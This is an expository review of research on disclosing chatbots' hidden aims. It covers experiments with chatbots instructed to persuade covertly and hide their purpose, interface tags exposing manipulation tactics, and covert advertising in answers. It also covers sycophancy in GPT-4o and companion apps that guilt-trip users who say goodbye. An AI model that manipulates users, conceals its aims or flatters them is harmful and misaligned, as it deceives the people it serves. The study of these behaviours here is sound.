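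Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think the risk of a reminder depends on the conversation, and that one may do less harm when the subject is less emotional. They want researchers to work out when an app should show one. New York requires a reminder at least every three hours, so a company could show it early, while a user is asking about recipes, but couldn't postpone it if the third hour ended while she was describing how alone she feels.

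## Experiments that reveal hidden aims or teach how models are trained

Most users learn nothing new from a reminder that a companion is software. The sycophancy banner added a little, but only about something the chatbot "may" do. Other researchers have shown people facts they were unlikely to guess, such as a particular chatbot's instructions. Some have taught people how developers train models before having a model try to persuade them. Both approaches fall short of full knowledge but come closer to it than a banner does.

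### One card with two different messages

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a July 2026 experiment in which 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot for two to six rounds. The researchers presented the chatbot as outreach from a campaign for that policy. They instructed it to persuade people with facts and evidence, and not to admit that this was its goal. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

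One group saw no label. A second group saw a card before the chat identifying their partner as an AI chatbot, and a banner repeated this during the conversation. The third group's card also included the position the chatbot would argue for, its actual instructions, and its orders to hide its purpose. Their banner added that "this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion".

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the group that saw no label, 13.1 points in the group that saw the AI label and 6.3 points in the group that learned the chatbot's aim. The AI label also had almost no effect on how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found it. This is unsurprising, because at least 98% of each group knew they had talked to an AI. Almost 30% of the people who saw no label remembered seeing one.

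This design comes close to the comparison needed to test Baier's warning about fragile trust, in which some people learn a harmless fact and others a damaging one. Only the damaging fact changed anything, so merely reading a notice about the chatbot was not the cause, though a little doubt remains because the card with the damaging fact was also longer. People who read the instructions rated the chatbot about five points colder out of 100 and argued with it more in their heads. They also wanted stronger penalties for the campaign, so they blamed the people behind the chatbot as well as the chatbot.

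About half of the persuasion survived the disclosure. Some of that may be reasonable, since a juror who knows that a barrister is paid to argue one side can still find the evidence convincing. For the same reason, some of the persuasion that was lost may have come from good arguments. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also revealed three things at once, the aim, the method and the order to conceal both, so they can't tell which mattered most.

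### Disclosure message by message

A persuader can change tactics during a conversation, and a card shown at the beginning can't reflect those changes. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested an interface called DISARM that comments on a chatbot's replies as they arrive.

The 488 American participants first rated how true they found eight statements, from 0 to 100. Each participant then chose a topic from the statements they believed least and were least sure about, and asked a chatbot for advice on it. The chatbot ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and had a harmful aim it was supposed to hide. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. It could choose from 17 tactics, including flattery, false scarcity and appeals to authority.

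Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a private plan that committed it to at most one tactic and one hidden incentive. The researchers showed 238 of the participants disclosures based on these plans, starting after the third reply. A notice appeared in the middle of the screen, warning that the chatbot could be manipulative and naming the type of pressure in its latest message. Tags also appeared under any earlier replies that had used a tactic, so participants could see that the manipulation had begun before the warning.

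After a short tutorial, participants could look at the disclosures or ignore them. Every later reply that used a tactic had a tag marking the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Anyone who clicked on the reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, with the name of the tactic, a sentence on how it might be affecting them and a description of the incentive behind it. Participants could also open a running count of the tactics and incentives at any time. The other 250 participants talked to the same chatbot without these features.

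Everyone sent seven to ten messages and then rated the statement again. Belief moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without disclosures and 3.3 points with them, or 78% less. Adjusted for topic, the difference between the groups was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3).

However, individuals varied widely. If changes in belief roughly follow a bell curve, about 30% of people who saw disclosures still moved further towards the aim than the average person who saw none.

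Participants also rated the chatbot and its advice before they learned what the experiment was about.

| Rating from 1 to 7 | Without disclosures | With disclosures | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is ethical | 4.59 | 2.81 | −0.85 |
| It had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 | −0.84 |
| It is reliable | 4.78 | 3.23 | −0.78 |
| It is capable | 5.09 | 4.09 | −0.52 |
| I plan to act on some of its advice | 4.24 | 3.23 | −0.52 |

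Ratings of the chatbot's ethics and intentions fell more than ratings of its capability, as one would expect, since participants had learned about its aims and not its skill. Their plans to act on its advice also fell less than their opinion of its motives. Stated trust also fell more than influence in the trial of sycophancy warnings, but that trial found only slight changes in trust and no clear change in influence, whereas DISARM greatly reduced both.

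### How people answered a chatbot they knew was manipulating them

Smith and colleagues classified all 1,927 messages that the disclosure group wrote. In 40.5% of them, the participant continued the conversation without resisting. People disputed the substance of the advice in 28.4% of messages and tried to redirect the chatbot in 24.0%, for instance by asking for other options. They challenged its motives in only 4.6%.

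People were probably less passive than the first figure suggests. They sent an average of about eight messages each, and the disclosures began only after the chatbot's third reply. If the researchers counted the opening messages, as the total suggests, more than a third of the messages came from people who had not yet seen a warning. People can also write cooperative messages while having private doubts. Participants who resisted less tended to move further towards the chatbot's aim, but the correlation was modest (r = 0.28), and people who were harder to persuade may simply have argued more.

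People who saw DISARM's tags and disputed the advice without mentioning the chatbot's motives may still have used the tags to decide which claims to question. Similarly, a shopper who learns that a salesman earns a commission on the larger, more expensive oven usually asks why she needs the larger size rather than accusing him of greed.

### Learning the truth afterwards

At the end, the researchers told both groups that the chatbot had been instructed to manipulate them and explained its goal. Participants then rated the advice again. Among those who had seen no disclosures, the average intention to act on it fell from 4.24 to 3.63. That was still higher than the 3.23 the disclosure group had reported before the debrief, when they had seen only the tags.

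Finding out for certain after the conversation therefore changed people's plans less than seeing tags during it. One possible reason is that a person who has spent ten minutes working out how to follow a plan may find her own reasons for it, and these don't disappear when she learns why the chatbot suggested it. But the tags also explained particular phrases, while the debrief covered only the chatbot's instructions and aim, so the extra detail could account for the difference. The researchers didn't ask participants to rate the original statement again, so nobody knows how much of the 15-point change in belief remained.

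The experience also made people more suspicious of other assistants. In both groups, agreement that AI assistants are honest about their aims fell by about half a point. Those who had used DISARM also became less confident that assistants have their users' best interests at heart, while the other group's confidence barely changed. Some of that suspicion may be healthy, but the participants had learned only about a chatbot that researchers had built to mislead them.

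Two weaknesses make the 78% reduction hard to interpret. Participants had just read, in the researchers' own interface, that the chatbot was manipulating them, so some may have reported a smaller change in belief because they guessed that the researchers expected it. The researchers also did not test the tags on an honest chatbot. If false tags would have made people reject good advice just as readily, the disclosures made people more resistant to advice without helping them judge it.

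### Where the disclosures came from

DISARM could identify the chatbot's tactics because it had access to the chatbot's plan. Outside a laboratory, a protective tool would usually have only the text of the conversation. Two of the researchers tried labelling the tactics and incentives in 100 replies using only the text. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa between 0.35 and 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model given the same task agreed with them hardly more than chance would predict, with a kappa between 0.01 and 0.11.

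A browser extension that warns people about manipulative replies is therefore not yet practical. A company could provide better disclosures because it can read its assistant's instructions and perhaps its private reasoning, but companies with something to hide have the least reason to disclose it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit, because anyone who runs a persuasive chatbot could also misstate its purpose.

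An assistant's tendency to flatter may be even harder to disclose. The chatbots in both experiments had explicit instructions to persuade, but if an assistant has only learned to flatter in training, DISARM has no plan to display.

### Advertisements inside the answer

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) also tested disclosure when the hidden aim is to sell something. They built a chatbot that resembled ChatGPT and that worked product recommendations into its answers. They randomly assigned 179 people to a version without advertisements, one with unlabelled advertisements or one that showed a "Sponsored" link below each reply containing an advertisement. Participants used it for tasks such as planning meals and writing cover letters.

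Roughly half of the people shown the advertising label did not notice it, and only a handful clicked on it. When the chatbot used GPT-4o, people found answers with unlabelled advertisements more credible and helpful than answers without advertisements. Some mistook product links for references. The label reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their willingness to take its suggestions, but the sizes of these effects are uncertain because each condition had only about 30 people per model.

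Many participants preferred to question the chatbot itself. About 18 asked it about the advertisements, and one complained that it had denied being paid to advertise.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of more than 5,000 titles. The participants believed they could keep the book they chose. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored". Among people who used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top, 22.4% chose one. Among those who used a chatbot instructed to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% did.

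Another group received a warning that the chatbot would promote some of the books, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each one. They still chose a sponsored book 55.5% of the time, 5.7 points less than the unlabelled group. That difference was not statistically significant, and the published margins of error are consistent with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of one. The comparison is also weaker because the researchers ran the labelled version in a second study a few weeks later and did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

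The label may have had so little effect partly because it appeared only beside the sponsored books. The models praised those books, but they also gave the others short, flat descriptions and added reservations about them. These descriptions and reservations were the strongest predictors of whether someone chose a sponsored book. A reader who saw "Sponsored" beside a thriller might discount the praise for it, but had no reason to suspect the flat description of the book next to it. Occasionally, a model presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

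Participants also had little reason to resist. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so these were as good as the others on average. Someone who knew this could sensibly take whichever book sounded enjoyable. In the airline tests by Maier and colleagues, by contrast, a traveller could pay twice as much for a similar flight.

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead, and between 30% and 39% kept it. The researchers then explained the experiment, identified the sponsored books and offered the choice again. In the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along. They evidently learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels,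 perhaps that the chatbot had been trying to persuade them and not just showing them ads.

People who do notice a label seem to want the advertisement kept apart from the answer. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare replies that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. Labelling the advertisement as sponsored shifted their preference towards placing it at the end. However, they were judging finished replies, and the researchers did not test whether the advertisement's position affected what people bought.

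### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

Research on human advisers suggests that disclosure can make things worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of the coins in several jars. The estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance but got advice from someone who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, while others earned more if it was high. In some of the latter cases, the estimator was told about the conflict of interest.

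Advisers whose conflict of interest was disclosed gave higher figures than those whose conflict was kept secret. The estimators discounted the advice, but by less than the advisers had inflated it, so the disclosure left them worse off. The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, and may also feel freer to mislead people who have had fair warning.

Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013) that people trusted an adviser less after he disclosed a conflict of interest, but felt more pressure to follow his advice. Suppose a financial adviser tells a client that he earns a commission on a certain fund. If she then refuses the fund, she denies him money he has admitted he wants, and she may seem to be calling him dishonest. The pressure eased when someone else made the disclosure, or when people could decide in private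 or change their minds later.

Smith and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that disclosure alone can backfire, which is one reason they added explanations of how each tactic works to DISARM. Their disclosures also came from the interface rather than the chatbot, so participants could reject the chatbot's advice without seeming ungrateful for its honesty. Most people who use an assistant make their decisions in private, which should further reduce the pressure to follow its advice. That pressure could return if a companion character sounded hurt when a user turned down a paid upgrade, but none of these experiments involved a companion.

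The chatbots in these experiments also had little opportunity to exaggerate in response to a disclosure. In the policy experiment, the chatbot wasn't told which card a participant had seen. In the bookshop, the labels hardly changed how the models argued. But the company corresponds to the adviser with the coins, because it writes the instructions and sees the sales figures. A company that had to disclose its commissions could make its assistant more persuasive until sales recovered, and might feel justified because its customers had been warned. An experiment with fixed instructions can't detect this.

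### Acting out the training

All these disclosures concerned a particular chatbot. Researchers can also teach people how developers train models in general, which also tests Weizenbaum's expectation that an explanation would destroy the magic. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) created LLMimic, a tutorial in which people play the part of a model in training.

Participants in the tutorial first predicted the next word in a text, as a model does in pretraining. They then answered questions by following examples in the imitation stage, and chose between two acceptable answers in the preference stage. Throughout, they saw a score rise or fall, much as a model's loss or reward does. The examples included stereotypes, manipulative language and emotional appeals, so participants also learned how a model can come to persuade people.

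The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to this tutorial or to an 11-minute video about the history of AI. Each participant then talked with a persuasive chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money from them for no particular cause, or helped them choose a hotel while favouring certain "featured" ones.

Average trust in AI fell from 5.13 to 4.70 out of 7 after the tutorial, in which participants acted out the training, and from 4.91 to 4.54 after the history video. The two falls did not differ significantly, and both lessons covered the limitations of AI. Because everyone received one or the other, the experiment can't show how trust would have changed without a lesson.

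Yet people who had taken the tutorial were harder to persuade, with 42% lower odds of paying or choosing the favoured hotel. Odds are the number of people persuaded divided by the number not persuaded. If the chatbot persuaded 40 people in 100 after the video, it would persuade about 28 in 100 after the tutorial, or about 30% fewer. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a 4% to a 65% reduction in the odds.

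Sycophancy warnings had roughly the opposite effect, lowering trust without clearly changing influence. Judged by a trust survey alone, the tutorial would have seemed to do no more than the video. People who took the tutorial rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful than the others did, but were less likely to follow its recommendation. They may have understood its behaviour better without thinking worse of it.

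It is less clear that the tutorial made people better at telling good requests from bad ones. The chatbot's success rate fell in all three situations, including the request for charity. Among those who paid, people who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity than the others did ($72 against $62) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61), which Fan and colleagues take as a sign of discernment. But these averages leave out everyone who paid nothing. Because the tutorial affected who paid, the comparison is no longer between randomly assigned groups.

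### When a lesson makes people doubt correct answers

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reported a more discouraging result from a shorter lesson. In the study, 19 Estonian students in their last year of school spent about four minutes reading a text about how ChatGPT predicts words, where it goes wrong and how to use it well. Another 17 read only a brief introduction. All of them then worked on eight mathematical puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong in half the cases.

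| | After the lesson | After the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected correct advice | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Made the right choice about the advice | 57.2% | 62.5% |

The last row is calculated from the two above it. The fall in wrong answers accepted was not statistically significant, but the rise in correct answers rejected was. The students who had read the lesson seem to have become more suspicious of all the advice without getting better at spotting mistakes. They had learned that ChatGPT can be wrong, but they still had to solve the puzzles to work out which four of the eight answers were wrong.

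With only 36 students, the experiment could easily have missed a useful benefit. Puppart and Aru cite earlier studies in which short texts reduced people's acceptance of wrong AI advice. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) also reports that an AI literacy lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. The results may differ partly because the lessons covered different things. A student who learns only that a model predicts words has no particular reason to doubt one answer more than another, while practice in checking answers gives her a skill she can use.

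Teaching users can also change the advice itself, because the assistant responds to what they type. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) found that when users included their own mistakes in a conversation, both the AI's feedback and the users' final work got worse. Training in AI literacy and prompt writing made the AI less likely to repeat users' incorrect rankings back to them, but their mistakes still affected its advice. Dorota might get a more balanced answer if she described the quarrel without first saying that her brother was being unreasonable, but she would have to know that her wording mattered and be calm enough at one in the morning to change it.

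### Comparing the designs

The table shows these results alongside those of the June 2026 trial of sycophancy warnings. "Not measured" in the fourth column means the researchers did not measure whether people would use the chatbot again.

| What people learned | When | Stated trust | Continued use | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is an AI (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Before and during the chat | Practically unchanged | Not measured | Practically unchanged |
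| It may agree with users who are wrong (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Throughout the chat | Slightly lower | Stated intention slightly lower | No clear change |
| Its aim and instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Before and during the chat | Lower warmth; seen as more manipulative | Not measured | About half as much persuasion |
| Its tactics and incentives (Smith and colleagues) | From the third reply onwards | Much lower | Not measured | 78% less change in belief |
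| Its aim, for people who had seen no tags (Smith and colleagues) | After the chat | Lower ratings of the advice | Not measured | Weaker intention to act; belief not measured again |
| Which replies contained advertisements (Tang and colleagues) | With each reply | Lower | Not measured | Less inclination to take suggestions |
| Which books were sponsored (Salvi and colleagues) | Before and during the chat | Not measured | Not measured | No clear change |
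| How developers train models (Fan and colleagues) | Before the chat | Fell as much as after a history video | Not measured | Odds of persuasion 42% lower |
| How ChatGPT works and fails (Puppart and Aru) | Before the puzzles | Not measured | Not measured | No clear change for wrong advice; less use of correct advice |

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr provide the best evidence that content matters, because they put both messages in the same places and randomly assigned people to them. Their experiment also shows that a banner can work. People who read that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion knew what it was doing in that conversation and which way it was pushing them. The sycophancy banner described only a possibility and left readers to decide whether it applied to them.

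There is less evidence that timing matters. DISARM's disclosures appeared beside the phrases they described and had a larger effect than the card, but the two experiments used different chatbots, tactics and topics. None of the experiments in the table varied the timing of a disclosure while keeping its content the same. Specific and timely disclosure may not be enough, since the bookshop's labels were both and achieved little. It may not be necessary either, since LLMimic's lesson was general and came before the conversation, yet appears to have reduced persuasion.

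The experiments also differed in what people had to do to resist the chatbot. In the DISARM and policy experiments, a chatbot tried to change people's minds, so they could resist by keeping the views they already had. A flattering chatbot reinforces those views, so people can resist it only by doubting themselves. A tag under the reply that called Dorota's brother unreasonable might help her do this, or she might decide that the tag was wrong. Researchers could test whether tags help by adding DISARM's to the flattering chatbot from the June trial, with a neutral chatbot for comparison.

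Such a tag would probably lose some of its effect with repetition. Smith and colleagues and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr both warn that people may get used to disclosures, and each tested only one conversation. Their participants were also paid to talk to a chatbot they had never used before. Those in the DISARM experiment had to send at least seven messages, however little they trusted the replies. In the policy experiment, people could stop after two rounds, but those who had read the chatbot's instructions wrote slightly more messages than those who had seen no label (3.4 against 3.0), perhaps because they wanted to argue with it.

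## What users did when a product's design came to light

The participants in those experiments had little to lose when they learned what a chatbot was doing. People who have used a product for months could lose saved conversations, habits and sometimes a relationship, and they can also leave. In several episodes since 2023, users like these learned about a product's design, though usually at the same time as the product changed.

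### Replika removes erotic role-play

On 3 February 2023, in the case that later led to the fine, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content on Replika. Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, without warning them. Companions that had been flirting with their users now answered, "let's change the subject." About half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion, and many were paying $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life for it.

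All users learned about persona design was that Luka could change a companion's character overnight. They learned nothing new about how Luka trained the model or used their messages, and many reportedly didn't know why the change had happened or how long it would last. Users also lost a feature they had paid for, so their reactions don't show how the knowledge alone would have affected them.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023. After Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day and positive posts from 24 to 60. The share of posts that were negative rose by about 11 percentage points, whereas it had barely moved in the same weeks of 2022. Sadness was the most common emotion in the later posts, although its lead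 over anger was not statistically significant. Moderators posted links to suicide prevention services.

Anger at Luka is some evidence that users trusted the company less, but it does not show whether they trusted their companions less. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about the end of AI relationships, found that reactions depended more on whom users blamed than on what had happened. Some blamed the company, some blamed the companion and some saw no difference between them. A user who thinks that Luka has silenced her companion can be furious with Luka and still trust the companion. According to *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), others concluded that their companion was no longer the same entity, even though they could still open the app and find the same account.

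On 24 March, Luka let anyone who had joined before 1 February go back to the earlier version. The Reddit data end before then and don't show how many people cancelled, stayed or returned. No one measured whether users took less of their companions' advice.

A survey of 101 Replika users offers some evidence about those who stayed. It seems to have taken place after the removal, since the researchers worried that it had attracted loyal customers who had been especially active during the episode. These users felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a close family member. In a second survey, 120 users rated how much they would mourn different losses from 0 to 100. Losing Replika averaged 64, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. De Freitas and colleagues recruited the first group from Reddit and the second from Replika's official channels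 with the help of its chief executive, so anyone who had left in disgust was unlikely to answer either survey.

### GPT-4o is withdrawn, restored and retired

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that it publicly called sycophantic, a fault it blamed partly on users' ratings. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o on 7 August, many ChatGPT users demanded the old model back, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI described GPT-5 as an improvement because it reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". By then, anyone following the news could have learned that OpenAI thought GPT-4o had once flattered people and that some users depended on it too much.

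The protests do not establish that trust survives such knowledge, because the model people defended in August was not the version OpenAI had withdrawn in April, and many protesters may never have read the April statements. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days in August 2025. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Both papers classify posts by what people wrote, so nobody knows how many of the writers had heard about the flattery, or whether those who had heard believed it.

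Relationships mattered in both collections. Lai found language about attachment in 27% of posts and about depending on GPT-4o for work in 13%. Some people had named the model, and one wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another said that GPT-4o was "not just LLM, code to me", which suggests that this person knew what GPT-4o was but found that description incomplete.

Wu looked at the reasons people gave for keeping GPT-4o. The most common, in 37% of the posts that gave any, combined trust, emotional support, a sense of safety and the continuity of a relationship, so the figure doesn't measure trust alone. The most common subject overall was OpenAI's response to users and whether they could trust the company. Many people evidently praised the assistant while criticising its developer. One post in Lai's collection asked people not to hate GPT-5, because "It's not its fault that OpenAI is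 greedy." Manzini and colleagues drew the same distinction between trusting an assistant and trusting the company behind it.

Users also had reasons other than attachment. Some said they had built GPT-4o into their work, and others objected to losing the choice of model. Lai found demands about rights, consent or choice in 52% of posts that used words such as "forced", compared with about 15% of the rest. Only 31 posts used such words, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A person can complain about losing a choice with any product, whether or not they trust it.

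Another disclosure came in September, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the service might switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had picked. Users who thought they were confiding in GPT-4o could have been talking to a different model. OpenAI presented this as a safety measure, but Wu found that users complained about such interventions themselves. Users who might forgive a company for training a model to be too agreeable can still resent it for switching models without asking.

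OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that subscribers had wanted the model back because they liked its warmth and needed time to move their work, but that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. This is the best available figure on continued use, but it is weak evidence about trust. OpenAI had made other models the default, and most people seldom change a default. The percentage also appears to include people on the free plan, who couldn't choose GPT-4o. And since hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, 0.1% is still hundreds of thousands of people, far more than the 6,270 accounts in Wu's study.

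Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o, though people who had moved on had less reason to keep posting under a hashtag about saving it. Lai suggests that users couldn't imagine taking "Rui" to another company because they thought of him as inseparable from GPT-4o. By contrast, an earlier study by Jaime Banks, which Lai discusses, found that some users of a companion app called Soulmate tried to recreate their companions on other services after it closed.

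The protests may be a sign of the model's influence on users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. The evidence doesn't distinguish this from ordinary loyalty to a useful product. In February, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users were protesting again, partly because they found the newer model cold. By then they had had ten months to learn about the sycophancy, so ignorance is a weaker explanation than it was in August, though still possible.

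### The Koko trial and its misleading summary

Koko is a peer-support service for mental health. In a trial in late 2022, volunteers could have OpenAI's GPT-3 draft a reply, which they then edited, sent or rejected. About 4,000 people took part, and the trial produced some 30,000 messages. In January 2023, co-founder Rob Morris wrote on Twitter that people had rated these messages significantly higher than those written by humans alone, and that response times had halved. He added that the messages stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped write them, because "simulated empathy feels weird, empty."

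By Morris's later account, Koko did not test how users react to learning how a product is made, because no group of users went from not knowing about the AI to knowing about it. His tweet seemed to describe users who liked something, learned how it was made and stopped liking it. But he later told Gizmodo (*A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*) that the "people" in the tweet were himself and his team. He said that Koko had told users about the AI when they joined and had marked each message "written in collaboration with Koko Bot".

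Accounts conflict on what users knew. Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* reported that users seemed to have received no advance warning. *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023) confirms that the label existed but says that it gave no details of the bot's role and that Morris had no official data to share. A person in distress could easily overlook such a label, or take it to mean that software had corrected the spelling.

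The trial doesn't support the famous summary, whether or not users noticed and understood the label. If they did, the trial suggests the opposite, since they gave high ratings to messages they knew a machine had helped to write. If they didn't, it shows only that people can like AI-assisted messages when they don't know about the AI's help.

Morris told Gizmodo that he had begun to recognise the AI's phrasing, which was well written but formulaic. He had probably read far more of the messages than any one recipient, and a phrase that comforts someone once can seem empty after many readings. His team ended the trial after a few days because it "felt kind of sterile", so it is unknown whether users would have kept coming back.

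### Use after advertising and policy changes

Advertising in ChatGPT is easier to interpret in one respect, because it added a visible commercial element without taking away a companion. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), few users dismissed the ads in the first six weeks. But users may have ignored them instead, which takes less effort, and OpenAI didn't publish the dismissal rate.

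Outside figures do not show users leaving ChatGPT in large numbers. In June 2026, four months after the advertisements began, the app reached a billion monthly users even as public feeling about AI worsened, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). In the same month, Hale (2026) reported in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* that more people were choosing Gemini. Neither figure isolates the effect of advertising. Market share can fall without any loss of users if a rival is growing faster, and total users can rise while some of those who saw the advertisements leave.

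People also continued to ask for advice. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports OpenAI data showing that requests for advice overtook requests for help with writing, while work-related requests fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of consumer requests. The shift may have started before the advertisements did, and new users may account for much of it. Still, if advertising had made people generally unwilling to trust ChatGPT's advice, the share of requests seeking advice would probably have fallen.

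Users may respond by confiding less instead of leaving, which a count of monthly users would not show. *Monetizing Intelligence* cites a survey in which users of AI assistants said they would be less willing to use personalisation once advertising arrived. Price also matters, since people may dislike advertising but still prefer it to paying. In the experiments in *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026), people on ChatGPT's free plan preferred an ad-supported version, while subscribers preferred to keep paying.

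Other news has made people leave. According to Sensor Tower (2026), which tracks app use, American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% in a single day on 28 February 2026, after OpenAI made a deal with the Department of War. Over the four days to 3 March, daily uninstalls averaged three times their level in the previous 30 days, during which OpenAI had introduced advertisements and retired GPT-4o. Neither change seems to have driven away as many people as the military deal did, although an average can hide a brief spike and only some American users saw advertisements at first.

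The contract concerned the company's conduct and revealed nothing about how ChatGPT worked. Users also had an obvious alternative in Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, had declined a similar partnership. Claude overtook ChatGPT in American downloads. Some users will leave when they object strongly to what a company does and have somewhere else to go, which counts against the idea that users are too resigned or dependent to do so. But people can uninstall an app without closing their account, and Sensor Tower's percentages don't show what share of users left or how many later returned.

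No comparable public figures seem to exist for changes in data policy, and even good figures would be hard to interpret. When Anthropic began to train on personal chats in 2025, users who objected could turn off the training setting and stay, and others could stay after clicking through the notice without reading it. To distinguish both groups from users who accepted the policy, researchers would need to know how many people changed the setting and whether those who left it alone understood it.

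### Companions that delay a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when users tell an AI companion that they are leaving. In earlier conversations from three sources, between 12% and 23% of users said goodbye before they left, and those in longer conversations were more likely to do so. A goodbye therefore gives the app a clear signal that it is about to lose the user's attention.

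The researchers tested six companion apps with 200 farewells each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies tried to keep the user from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty or curious. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced none, which shows that a companion can function without such replies. The test doesn't show whether the other companies deliberately designed these replies or the models picked them up from dramatic fiction and users' own characters.

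De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with a neutral farewell or one of five messages modelled on the apps' own. Participants could then end the conversation or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later study, 1,137 other people read one of the exchanges, imagined that they used the app and said how likely they would be to stop using it. The last column of the table comes from that study, which used a plainer neutral farewell.

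| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Messages the user then sent | Extra seconds in the chat | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Before you go, there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to leave | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer first | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| You're leaving already? | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
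| Please don't leave, I need you | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five messages kept people in the chat longer. Curiosity explained the effect of the promise to say one more thing, while anger helped explain why people wrote more after the other messages. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The promise worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so its effect didn't depend on attachment.

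In the second study, people rated all five messages as more manipulative than the neutral farewell. The more manipulative a message seemed, the more inclined people were to quit the app, warn others about it or hold the company liable. Yet the curiosity message, which kept people longest, did not raise their intention to quit. Its polite tone may have offset the harm to the company's reputation. A company that tracked both engagement and complaints would therefore have a reason to drop the clingy messages and keep the curiosity message.

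Of these cases, this one comes closest to showing how users react when they recognise a tactic, and their reaction depends on the tactic. But nobody told participants that companies earn more when users stay, which might have changed how they saw a friendly "one more thing". Participants who said they intended to quit were also talking about an imaginary app, so they had nothing to lose by leaving. Someone who has talked to a Replika for two years might recognise the same guilt trip and forgive it, as people forgive a needy friend.

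### The users nobody hears from

People who post about losing a companion are rarely typical of its users. Lai's 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, an average of nearly four each, and the people in Wu's study averaged almost ten. Mildly annoyed users had little reason to write, and those relieved to be rid of an overly agreeable assistant had even less. People also write for an audience on social media, so a post about grief may exaggerate or simplify what the writer felt.

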